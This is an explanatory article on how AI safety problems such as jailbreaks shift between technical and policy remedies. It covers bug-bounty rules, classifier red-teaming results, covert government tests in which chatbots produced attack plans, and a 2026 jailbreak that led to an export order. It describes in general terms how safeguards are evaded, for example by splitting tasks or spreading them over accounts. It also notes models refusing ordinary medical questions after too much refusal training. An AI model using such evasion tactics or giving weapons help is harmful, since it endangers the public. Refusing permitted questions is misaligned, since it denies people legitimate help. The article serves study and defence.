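# AI safety problems that move between technical fixes and policy fixes

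## What it means to treat a safety problem as technical or as policy

When an AI system causes harm, or looks likely to, there are two broad kinds of remedy. A technical fix is a change to the model, or to the software around it, that makes a harmful outcome less likely whatever users intend. A policy fix is a rule, duty, penalty or access condition that a company, court or government places on people or organisations. For example, if a chatbot will explain how to make a poison, its developer can apply a technical fix by retraining it to refuse, or a policy fix by forbidding customers to ask and closing the accounts of those who do.

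Reclassification is a change in people's opinion about which kind of fix a problem needs, and so in who they expect to act. It has happened to jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards against giving harmful help), to prompt injection (instructions hidden in material an AI system reads, which the system then obeys), and to hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact). It has also happened to biological knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses, to conversations about suicide and self-harm, and to the sexualised images that users made with the chatbot Grok. In June 2026 a single jailbreak of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 went from a gap in a filter to the subject of an export order and back. Some researchers doubt that safety is a property of models apart from their use, but somebody has to act on these problems whether or not they are right.

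### Where a fix can go

A language model is a program that learns to produce text from examples rather than following rules that programmers wrote by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides the work of making one into stages. Developers first collect and clean an immense amount of text from across the internet. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the model learns the patterns in that text. Post-training then shapes how it answers. For instance, people rate sample answers, and the training procedure adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. Finally, engineers build the model into a system. GPT-5 is a model, for example, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. Other companies can build their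 own products on top, such as a customer service chatbot.

Counting the rules that surround the finished product, there are seven places where somebody can apply a fix.

| Place | Kind of fix | Who can act | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Technical | The developer, before training starts | The developer, which pays for the filtering; scientists and doctors, who get a model that knows less |
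| Training | Technical | The developer | The developer; users whose harmless questions the model refuses |
| Classifiers | Technical | The developer, or a company that builds a product on the model | Whoever runs the classifier pays for computing; users wait longer and lose some harmless answers |
| Permissions of the surrounding software | Technical | The developer, the maker of the product, often the user | Users, who must approve steps or do without some functions |
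| Access conditions | Policy | The developer, or a government | Applicants, who give up some privacy; people who cannot prove who they are |
| Usage policy | Policy | The company that offers the system | Customers; researchers whose safety tests look like abuse |
| Law | Policy | Legislatures, regulators, courts | Developers, and through prices their customers; taxpayers |

Filtering the training data is the deepest technical fix because it aims to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge in the first place. It works better for whole fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It is difficult to apply to dual-use knowledge, which serves both legitimate work and serious harm. Research on pathogens that might help an attacker, for example, also helps people who develop vaccines. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a guide from the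 Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, adds that a model can piece together a dangerous capability from harmless-looking sources and that a user can paste the missing knowledge into the prompt.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes its behaviour but leaves most of its knowledge in place. Someone who can retrain the model can sometimes undo the refusals with a few dozen harmful examples. New wordings of harmful requests also keep getting past the refusals, and one public effort gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Developers respond by training on the attacks they know of, but too much of this training makes the model refuse ordinary medical questions.

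A classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it labels harmful. Its developer must choose how strict it is. A strict classifier misses less, but it has a wide safety margin, meaning that it deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless. A patient attacker can still evade it by splitting a task into innocent-looking steps or spreading it over several accounts.

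Permissions protect people even when the model misbehaves. If the software around an AI agent will not send money until a human approves the payment, the agent cannot pay a thief on its own, no matter what text it has read. Waiting for approval also makes the agent slower and less useful, so users are tempted to turn such checks off.

Access conditions, usage policies and laws act on people. Under vetted access, a developer gives a model with fewer safeguards only to people whose identity and purpose it has checked, such as medical researchers who work on vaccines. A usage policy is a company's set of rules on what customers may do with its system. It takes little effort to write, but its effectiveness depends on monitoring, and some forms of misuse are hard to detect. Laws have the broadest reach, but lawmakers have little information about how developers test and monitor their models. In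 early 2026 a small number of jurisdictions were beginning to turn risk-management practices into legal requirements, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

A developer that publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, gives up most of these options. Anyone can then download the model and run it without the classifier. The only technical fixes that remain are those built into the model, and other people can remove them with further training.

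Developers use several fixes at once because each of them can fail. The risk that remains after all practical safeguards is the residual risk, which somebody has to accept, limit or insure. Much of the argument about reclassifying safety problems is about this risk. A problem tends to stay with engineers until they no longer expect to reduce the residual risk, and then they look for someone else to bear it.

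### When only the label changes

A real change of remedy has visible effects, such as engineers shipping a different model or a regulator gaining the power to fine. If a company moves a flaw from its list of bugs to a page of "known limitations", but the same team keeps working on it with the same budget, only the label has changed. If the company also disbands the team and tells customers to be careful, the remedy has changed too, probably for the worse, since customers cannot retrain the model.

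Labels affect what people report, even where the work itself doesn't change. If a flaw no longer counts as a bug, it may stop qualifying for the bug bounty, the programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and then nobody may be counting it.

Each case therefore raises the same four questions:

1. What prompted the change, new evidence about the problem or a new incentive, such as a lawsuit or a scandal?
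2. Who became responsible, and could they act?
3. Did measured harm fall?
4. Did anyone keep measuring it?

Reclassifying a safety problem as technical or as policy helps if the newly responsible party reduces the harm. It hides the problem if reporting, measurement or responsibility lapses. A reclassification can do both, as when a company reduces one form of a harm and stops counting another, and it can also do neither.

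### From blaming drivers to regulating cars

American road safety was reclassified in the 1960s, and almost sixty years of results are now available. Before then, the usual view was that drivers caused crashes and should prevent them, which suited a large and valuable industry. The Common Reader's *Corvairs Do Not Exist Anymore*, an essay on the period, relays the consumer advocate Ralph Nader's point that blaming drivers also shaped how people investigated and recorded accidents. An investigator looking for a bad driver has little reason to record how the steering column injured the driver's chest.

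Nader's best-selling attack on the car makers came out in November 1965. In September 1966, President Lyndon Johnson signed a law that let the federal government set safety standards for new cars. *Redefining Risks and Redistributing Responsibilities* (2004) describes the debate of those years as one between "crash avoidance" and "crashworthiness", which meant designing cars so that people survive a crash. Some safety advocates wanted devices that would make up for irresponsible behaviour because they had little hope of ending it.

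Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, called this kind of remedy a "technological fix", a phrase that Johnston (2018), in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*, dates to 1965. Weinberg took the car as an example from Nader. An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2021) quotes the reasoning that a safer car would cut deaths faster, and probably more surely, than a campaign for careful driving. The United States had 98.5 million licensed drivers in 1965 and only a few large car makers. But Weinberg also had reservations. In a passage that Newberry reproduces in *Technological Fix*, he calls such fixes "at best temporary expedients" that create new problems as they solve old ones.

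The 1966 law was a policy fix that required manufacturers to make technical changes. Courts moved in the same direction. According to the National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994), injured people have been able to sue a manufacturer since the early 1970s for the additional harm a defect caused them during a collision.

The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) publishes the official death rates. These figures come from FHWA's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (2026):

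| Year | Road deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 13,253 | 24.08 |
| 1961 | 36,285 | 4.92 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 5.50 |
| 1980 | 51,091 | 3.35 |
| 2000 | 41,945 | 1.53 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 1.19 |

The rate fell by 78% between 1966 and 2024, and the early estimate for 2025 from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026), which sets the vehicle standards, is lower again, at 1.10. The law may not account for all of this fall, though *Highway Safety 1979*, a report on the federal programmes, attributed the early part, a 39% fall since 1966, to federal standards and programmes for vehicles and highways.

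That was too generous, because the rate had already fallen by 80% between 1921 and 1961, when there were no federal standards for car design. It fell by about 3.9% a year in that period, compared with 2.6% a year after 1966. Starting the count in 1966 also makes the later decline look larger, because the rate had risen by 12% in the previous five years.

*Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015) estimates how many deaths each safety technology prevented. Kahane used records of fatal crashes, the safety equipment in each vehicle and NHTSA's estimates of how well each device works to calculate how many more people would have died without the equipment. For example, among 1,000 drivers who died in frontal collisions with other vehicles, in cars built to the standard of 1960, energy-absorbing steering columns would have saved 121. Lap-and-shoulder belts, if worn, would have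 saved another 369 of the remaining 879.

Deaths per mile among people in cars and light trucks fell by 81% from 1960 to 2012. Kahane estimates that vehicle technology cut the risk by 56% and everything else cut it by 57%. The two effects multiply, leaving 44% of 43%, or about 19%, of the original risk. The other factors include better roads, better emergency medicine, measures against drunk driving, and the large generation born after the Second World War growing out of its most dangerous driving years.

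The timing is even stronger evidence against the 1979 claim. In 1975 vehicle technology had lowered the risk by less than a tenth, because so many older cars were still on the road, and by 1983 the reduction was only 13%. Most of the early fall must have had other causes. The one abrupt gain from vehicle technology came between 1984 and 1988, when state laws got millions of people to fasten belts that had been in their cars for years. So even the 56% is partly due to rules for drivers.

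The change of remedy still helped. Rising deaths supplied evidence and Nader's book supplied political pressure, so the answer to the first question is some of both. Manufacturers became responsible for something they could change, and car buyers paid for it. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) estimates that the federal vehicle standards cost just over $1 trillion from 1968 to 2019, in higher prices and extra fuel. It values the benefits at $17.3 trillion, or $3.7 trillion without the value of lost quality of life. Manufacturers took on 44% of the cost voluntarily, so the rules don't account for the whole benefit. The totals come from NHTSA's studies of its own standards, which is a reason for some caution.

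Whether harm fell depends on the measure. Traffic deaths per mile dropped by 39% between 1966 and 1980, but slightly more people died in 1980 than in 1966 because Americans drove so much more. The same ambiguity arises with any AI system whose use is growing quickly.

NHTSA began to evaluate the standards' effects only in 1975, nine years after the law, and its national census of fatal crashes starts in the same year. By 2015 it had published 82 evaluations of individual standards and devices. Continued checking matters because a fix can itself cause harm, as Weinberg had warned. In the mid-1990s, critics said air bags were killing dozens of people. Manufacturers introduced redesigned air bags in 1998 and 1999, and NHTSA evaluated those as well.

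## Jailbreaks: left out of bug programmes, then partly brought back

In April 2023 OpenAI began paying outsiders to report flaws in its products, with rewards from $200 for minor findings up to $20,000 for exceptional ones (OpenAI, 2023). The detailed rules excluded jailbreaks from rewards and were published on the website of Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties for others. OpenAI explained there that model safety issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research (quoted in TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*). People could still report these issues through a separate form.

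OpenAI still wanted the reports so that its researchers could improve the model. The fix therefore stayed technical, but the terms on which outsiders could help changed.

### What the bug label decides

Pringle (2023), in *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty program’*, reported that OpenAI had accepted 14 flaws within about a day, paid an average of $1,287.50 and taken an average of two hours to give a verdict. OpenAI also promised to fix confirmed flaws promptly and to credit the finder if the report led to a change in code or configuration. Finders had to keep the details confidential until OpenAI authorised their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). In return they got safe harbour, a promise that the company would treat testing within the rules as legitimate.

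The form for jailbreaks came with none of these promises. Its users were also in a weaker legal position, because trying to get harmful answers out of a model usually violates the developer's usage policy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that safe harbour may not cover such tests if a company has excluded jailbreaks from its security programme. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models. In their view, a policy fix meant for abusers also threatens people who want to help with the technical fix.

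The right to publish is less clear-cut. A jailbreaker outside the programme has signed no agreement and can post the method on social media, as many do. That freedom is little use to a careful person, because criminals can read the post before the developer fixes the problem. A finder inside the programme had to wait for OpenAI's permission to publish. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, told TechTarget that this rule was "shortsighted", because the public should hear about problems that OpenAI chose not to fix.

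Google (2023) made the same distinction in October of that year. Its rules for AI products excluded jailbreaks and hallucinations, as content that users generate in their own sessions, but accepted prompt injections that secretly change a victim's account. The distinction comes from ordinary computer security, where the victim is usually another customer. It works well enough when a user coaxes a chatbot into rudeness, but badly when a user seeks help with weapons, because the people at risk may never have opened the product. Google kept the exclusion in October 2025, when it launched a separate programme for AI flaws that offered $20,000 for the worst attacks on users' accounts (SecurityWeek, *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*).

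By then some developers were paying for jailbreaks privately. In the summer of 2024 Anthropic offered invited researchers up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests. ARI's *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth* (2025) recounts that in May 2025 the company applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because the model might significantly help people with basic technical knowledge make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited attacks on the classifiers used in those protections.

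OpenAI followed in August 2025. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person whose single prompt got GPT-5 to answer all ten of the company's biological and chemical test questions. These terms largely meet OpenAI's own objection of 2023. Requiring one prompt to work on ten fixed questions makes a jailbreak an individual, discrete finding that a judge can check, and paying only the first finder limits the total payout.

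Yet the public rules on jailbreaks barely changed. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a Safety Bug Bounty for risks that are not conventional security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). It accepts prompt injection, for example, if the attack works at least half the time. Jailbreaks remain out of scope, except in occasional private campaigns on subjects such as biological risk. OpenAI may make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps", a test similar to the one it used three years earlier.

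### Why patching one jailbreak leaves others

Training gives a model a statistical boundary between what it answers and what it refuses. ARI, a policy group, illustrates this with a program that tells cats from dogs by the shape of their ears and pupils. The program draws a line between the two groups in its training pictures, and an odd enough picture will fall on the wrong side. A language model's boundary runs through a space with far more dimensions. Retraining on known attacks moves the boundary near those examples, but no collection of examples covers every case, and a model can absorb only so many.

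In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a technical report from FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 simple jailbreak components, mostly from public sources. These can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to patch jailbreaks one at a time.

OpenAI was right in 2023 that fixing one jailbreak doesn't fix the general problem. But ordinary software always has more bugs too, and companies still pay for the ones people find. Security engineers mostly try to make attacks difficult, expensive and risky enough that attackers give up or fail.

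Layers of classifiers make that possible for language models. If each of five layers stops 90% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, only 0.001% of attacks get through all five, by ARI's calculation. Independence is a generous assumption, since classifiers trained on the same examples tend to miss the same attacks. Developers can reduce this overlap by using different kinds of classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's paper on its newest classifiers, compared two classifiers that read the text of a conversation with a "probe" that reads the model's internal activity while it writes. The two text classifiers' judgements overlapped more with each other than the probe's did with a text classifier's, and combining a probe with a text classifier stopped more attacks than either alone.

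Nearly every model can be jailbroken, so it is more useful to ask how much skill, time and money an attacker needs. No current generative AI system is immune to misuse, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025). In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from December 2025, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute reported that the institute's testers had broken every system they tried, but that the time they needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours. Gleave, who has worked on such defences for a decade, was fairly pessimistic about them until recently but has become more hopeful, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

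### How hard the models are to break

Anthropic measured its classifiers by red-teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it fail. Cunningham and colleagues gave outside participants eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered up to $35,000 for a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all of them. An AI grader compared each answer with that of a model without safeguards. An answer counted as harmful if it earned at least half of the unprotected model's score, and a method that succeeded on more than five questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability. The team tested four designs in turn:

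| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
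| A probe that passes suspicious cases to a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last design without finding a universal jailbreak, which here means one that works on all eight questions. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find.

The saving in computing is large and easy to believe. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% extra computing, compared with 23.7% for the classifiers the company described in 2025. Low overhead matters for safety because it makes it practical for a company to run classifiers on all its traffic.

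The evidence that the last design is also the hardest to break is much weaker. At the third design's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would have found 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding one is almost no evidence of which design is better. Even at the first design's rate, the average would be only 3.7, and chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The team also changed the rewards and half of the questions before testing the third design, which makes comparisons with the first two less exact.

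A footnote in the same paper shows that a bounty can miss a universal jailbreak. No bounty hunter found one for the third design either, but expert red-teamers outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

In July 2026, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI compared companies by running the same attacks against four leading models. The attacks covered five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. The researchers assembled 1,000 attacks from randomly chosen components and another 500 with guidance from experts. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one subject.

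| Model (developer) | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

Expert guidance greatly increased the share of universal attacks against the weaker models. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose from about 2% to 46%. The experts mostly made fuller use of weaknesses that the random search had already found.

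For GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), investigators acted as ordinary users with bad intentions and secretly tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini that spring. They randomly assigned two of the platforms to a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and two to an attack on the electrical grid. Every platform's safeguards responded, for example by refusing or suspending the account. The investigators got past all of them with common techniques, and each platform produced a plan in less than 12 hours. They then checked through research, surveillance and interviews with experts that the plans were workable. The GAO identified the platforms only by letter in its results, so readers cannot tell which company did worse. A ranking would mean little anyway, because each platform was tested on only one scenario.

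### Why the results differ

Companies differ partly in how much they invest in defences. The weaker models in FAR.AI's comparison lacked defences that other developers had described publicly and already used in their products. Developers also choose which subjects to defend. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, so SpaceXAI could evidently fix a weakness when it worked on it. Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other four subjects.

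The rest of the difference comes from how the systems were tested. FAR.AI needed attacks that worked reliably, whereas the GAO needed one usable plan per platform and its investigators had hours to get it. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which are often stronger but require more resources. Anthropic may also have had an advantage. Cunningham and colleagues thank FAR.AI for red-teaming earlier versions of their classifiers, and a system should do well against a tester whose earlier attacks helped its developers improve it.

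FAR.AI also tried only 1,000 random attacks from 100 million possible combinations. It found no universal jailbreak, but if those attacks were a fair sample, up to about 3 in 1,000 combinations could still work, at the usual 95% confidence. That would be some 300,000 combinations. The test supports only the claim FAR.AI makes for it, that an attacker who searches this way will probably spend more than $14,000. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's public summary, calls the comparison "a floor, not a clean bill of health". A few days later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave cited a universal jailbreak that had made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks.

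### Which jailbreaks get a reporting channel

FAR.AI's table lists prices for finding a jailbreak with an existing toolkit. Using a jailbreak that somebody else has found can cost nothing. A high price therefore protects people only if developers hear about successful jailbreaks and block them before they spread, so the rules for reporting jailbreaks are part of the defence.

Google has given three reasons for keeping jailbreaks out of its bounty. The first, quoted by SecurityWeek, is that a programme for security vulnerabilities and abuse is not "the right format" for problems with content. Second, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explain in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Google's announcement of the new rules, that the feedback buttons inside its products record details its safety teams need for a diagnosis, such as the model version. Third, they say the remedy is long-term training of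 the whole model.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the reporting tools available to users. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and mark it as unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and cannot track the report. A separate form for illegal content carries a warning that Google may take no action. Both tools are designed for reporting a single bad answer and have no room to describe a method of attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also dispute that fixes must take so long, because some techniques let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

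They have the stronger argument on weapons. Google's buttons suit most everyday complaints, and a company that paid for every rude answer would soon regret it. But a form for serious cases could ask for the model version, and where repairs are slow, that is a reason to want reports sooner.

Some other companies have worse reporting channels. Meta excludes jailbreaks too, and SpaceXAI refers people to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper wrote to that address about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits is part of the reason, because acknowledging a report creates a record that an injured person could later use to prove negligence. They offer no direct evidence that this explains SpaceXAI's failure to respond further.

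Anthropic and OpenAI accept reports about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but only from researchers they have approved, who must sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Anthropic's covers even jailbreaks that it has already fixed. Many jailbreaks work on several companies' models, so a researcher who finds one may be unsure whether the agreement allows them to warn the other companies. The companies also grade the reports themselves, often on unpublished scales, and a company that advertises its model's resistance to attack has a reason to give low grades. Government testers have a separate private route. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute unreleased versions of its safeguards, as well as models with no safeguards, in 2025.

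Anthropic's terms for cyber jailbreaks are much more generous. In July 2026, it opened a channel on the bounty platform HackerOne for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, along with a draft severity scale. The US government had by then lifted the export order that one such jailbreak set off. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, but Anthropic doesn't pay for submissions. Researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they may tell other affected developers straight away.

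Barton-Cooper and Gleave infer that companies open up in response to outside pressure more than to the severity of the risk. The timing supports them, and the comparison is a good one because the same company treats two kinds of dangerous jailbreak so differently. But secrecy about biological and chemical jailbreaks may itself be a response to their severity, since nobody can repair the human body against a newly published way of making a poison, whereas developers can repair a published software flaw. The bounties for those jailbreaks also came before the cyber channel, and they pay. Outside pressure seems to be a better explanation for the cyber channel's openness than for companies' decisions to set up channels at all.

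Even so, the danger of publishing a recipe does not justify everything in these agreements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let companies keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but would allow researchers to warn governments and other developers, and to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. In the longer run, they want an independent body to receive reports, grade them and pass them to every affected company. Ordinary software has had such a body since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center in the United States. In July 2026, academics released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT, but it will achieve little unless AI developers respond.

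### The four questions

OpenAI and Google excluded jailbreaks for administrative reasons, because their bounties were built for a different kind of flaw. Neither cited evidence that jailbreaks had become less dangerous. The partial return had more to do with models coming close to being useful for making weapons and, later, a government intervening over a cyber jailbreak.

*Who became responsible, and could they act?* The developers stayed responsible throughout, and the results for Claude and GPT show that they could act. Outside researchers lost most of their standing. In FAR.AI's comparison, the two models that resisted jailbreaking came from companies that pay for some jailbreak reports, while the two that failed came from companies that direct people to report jailbreaks through buttons or an email address. Four companies are too few to show that bounties caused the difference, and a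 developer that spends heavily on classifiers is also likely to pay people to attack them.

*Did measured harm fall?* Nobody has measured whether jailbreaks now cause less harm. The tests count successful attacks on models, and some developers have made progress by that measure. Anthropic's first classifiers, for instance, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. But someone Claude refuses can try Grok, so progress at two companies reduces the danger to the public by less than their own figures imply.

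Companies kept measuring jailbreaks, mostly in private and by their own standards. FAR.AI's comparison, which The Cognitive Revolution calls the first systematic one, came more than three years after OpenAI excluded jailbreaks from its bug programme. Outsiders cannot tell how many serious jailbreaks people reported in the years between, or how many of those the developers fixed.

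## The Claude Fable 5 jailbreak of June 2026: from a filter gap to an export order and back

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone and had the company's strongest safeguards to date. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Because the two products shared a model, they differed mainly in their safeguards.

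Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Their report reached the US government. On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for every user. It had done so by midnight, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

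*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day with an improved classifier. Responsibility for the filter gap had passed from Anthropic's engineers to the Commerce Department and back in less than three weeks.

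### What each side said about the jailbreak

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In Sacks's account, which Rozenshtein (2026) sets out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, a "highly credible trusted partner" had demonstrated the bypass, the administration asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Officials went further in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround in Fable 5 that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5.

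Anthropic said on 12 June that it had seen the technique used to find "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities", and that other public models could find these without any bypass. A source close to the company told FOX Business that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The source also denied that Anthropic had ever refused to fix anything.

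Both accounts of the refusal could be mostly true. Anthropic may have been willing to repair the flaw but unwilling to withdraw the model in the meantime. That would fit a Politico report, which Bove relays, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily. A company can't repair a flaw in 90 minutes without knowing what it is, and officials who believed they were looking at a cyber weapon would not have wanted to wait.

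The two sides contradict each other on how serious the jailbreak was. The government's case depends on Amazon's reputation and on a report that neither Amazon nor the government published during the dispute. Amazon told FOX Business that it doesn't share the details of such discussions. Officials gave no public example of what the other five companies had found.

Anthropic bases its case on an experiment in which it gave other models the tasks from Amazon's report. It found that many less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. This is better evidence than a reputation because others could repeat the experiment, but they would need the prompts and the vulnerable code, which Anthropic did not include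 in its announcement.

The little outside evidence available favours Anthropic. The R Street Institute quotes a cybersecurity researcher who reviewed the findings and thought Amazon's team was "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government, examined the safeguards from before and after the repair. According to Anthropic, whose account is the only public one, CAISI's researchers found both extraordinarily strong. That finding is awkward for the officials who issued the order, because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department.

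The narrow account is therefore more likely to be right about what Amazon found. Nobody has published evidence that confirms or refutes the larger claim about the other five companies.

### Is using a model an export?

Export controls are rules on what American companies may send abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them and normally makes new ones through a public process. BIS can skip that process by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies at once.

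Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Those letters concern particular customers and often precede public rules, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. No earlier letter had covered every foreigner, and the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

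Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce based the letter on a regulation about military intelligence in specific countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied it to everyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States. Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

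A larger difficulty is that somebody who types a question into Fable 5 never receives the model. The question travels to a computer that Anthropic controls, and only an answer comes back. Export law does have a concept of a "deemed export", under which giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil counts as sending it to that person's home country. But Commerce would still have to show that Anthropic had released some technology. Rozenshtein considers three candidates:

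- **The weights.** These are the model itself, so they fit the law best. But they never leave Anthropic's servers, and a control on them would affect only the company's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to repair the flaw.
- **The answers.** The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include tools for cyberattacks. A sufficiently dangerous answer might qualify.
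- **Access to the running model.** The letter appeared to restrict this, and it is the hardest to defend. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet.

The essay in the Harvard Law Review adds two objections. The second theory doesn't match what Commerce did, because the department's letter named the models and did not mention particular answers. Also, BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because potential access reveals nothing.

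Commerce's best reply would be to point to distillation, in which somebody sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that Chinese laboratories do this to its models. If enough answers amount to a copy, access starts to look like a transfer. But in a similar case, the deemed-export rule exempts the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

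Three days after the order, before the letter was public, Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on its face. The later essay in the Harvard Law Review calls it novel and uncertain. The later assessment is more convincing, partly because the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if they already applied. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which made the case much less urgent.

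The export order, which required Anthropic to get a licence, was also hard to reconcile with the president's own policy. Ten days earlier, on 2 June, he had signed an executive order on advanced AI that set up voluntary testing and, according to the R Street Institute, explicitly ruled out mandatory licences for the most capable models.

Even if the order was lawful, it was a poor match for the danger, because it restricted people by nationality when the danger depended on what they meant to do. It would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 but barred a Canadian hospital's security team. The R Street Institute notes that an American could also have passed answers to anyone abroad. The order closed these gaps only because Anthropic couldn't apply it selectively and had to shut off access for everyone. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same work, even the full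 shutdown achieved little, since those models stayed online.

### The repair

The technical fix was a new classifier that Anthropic trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. If it blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

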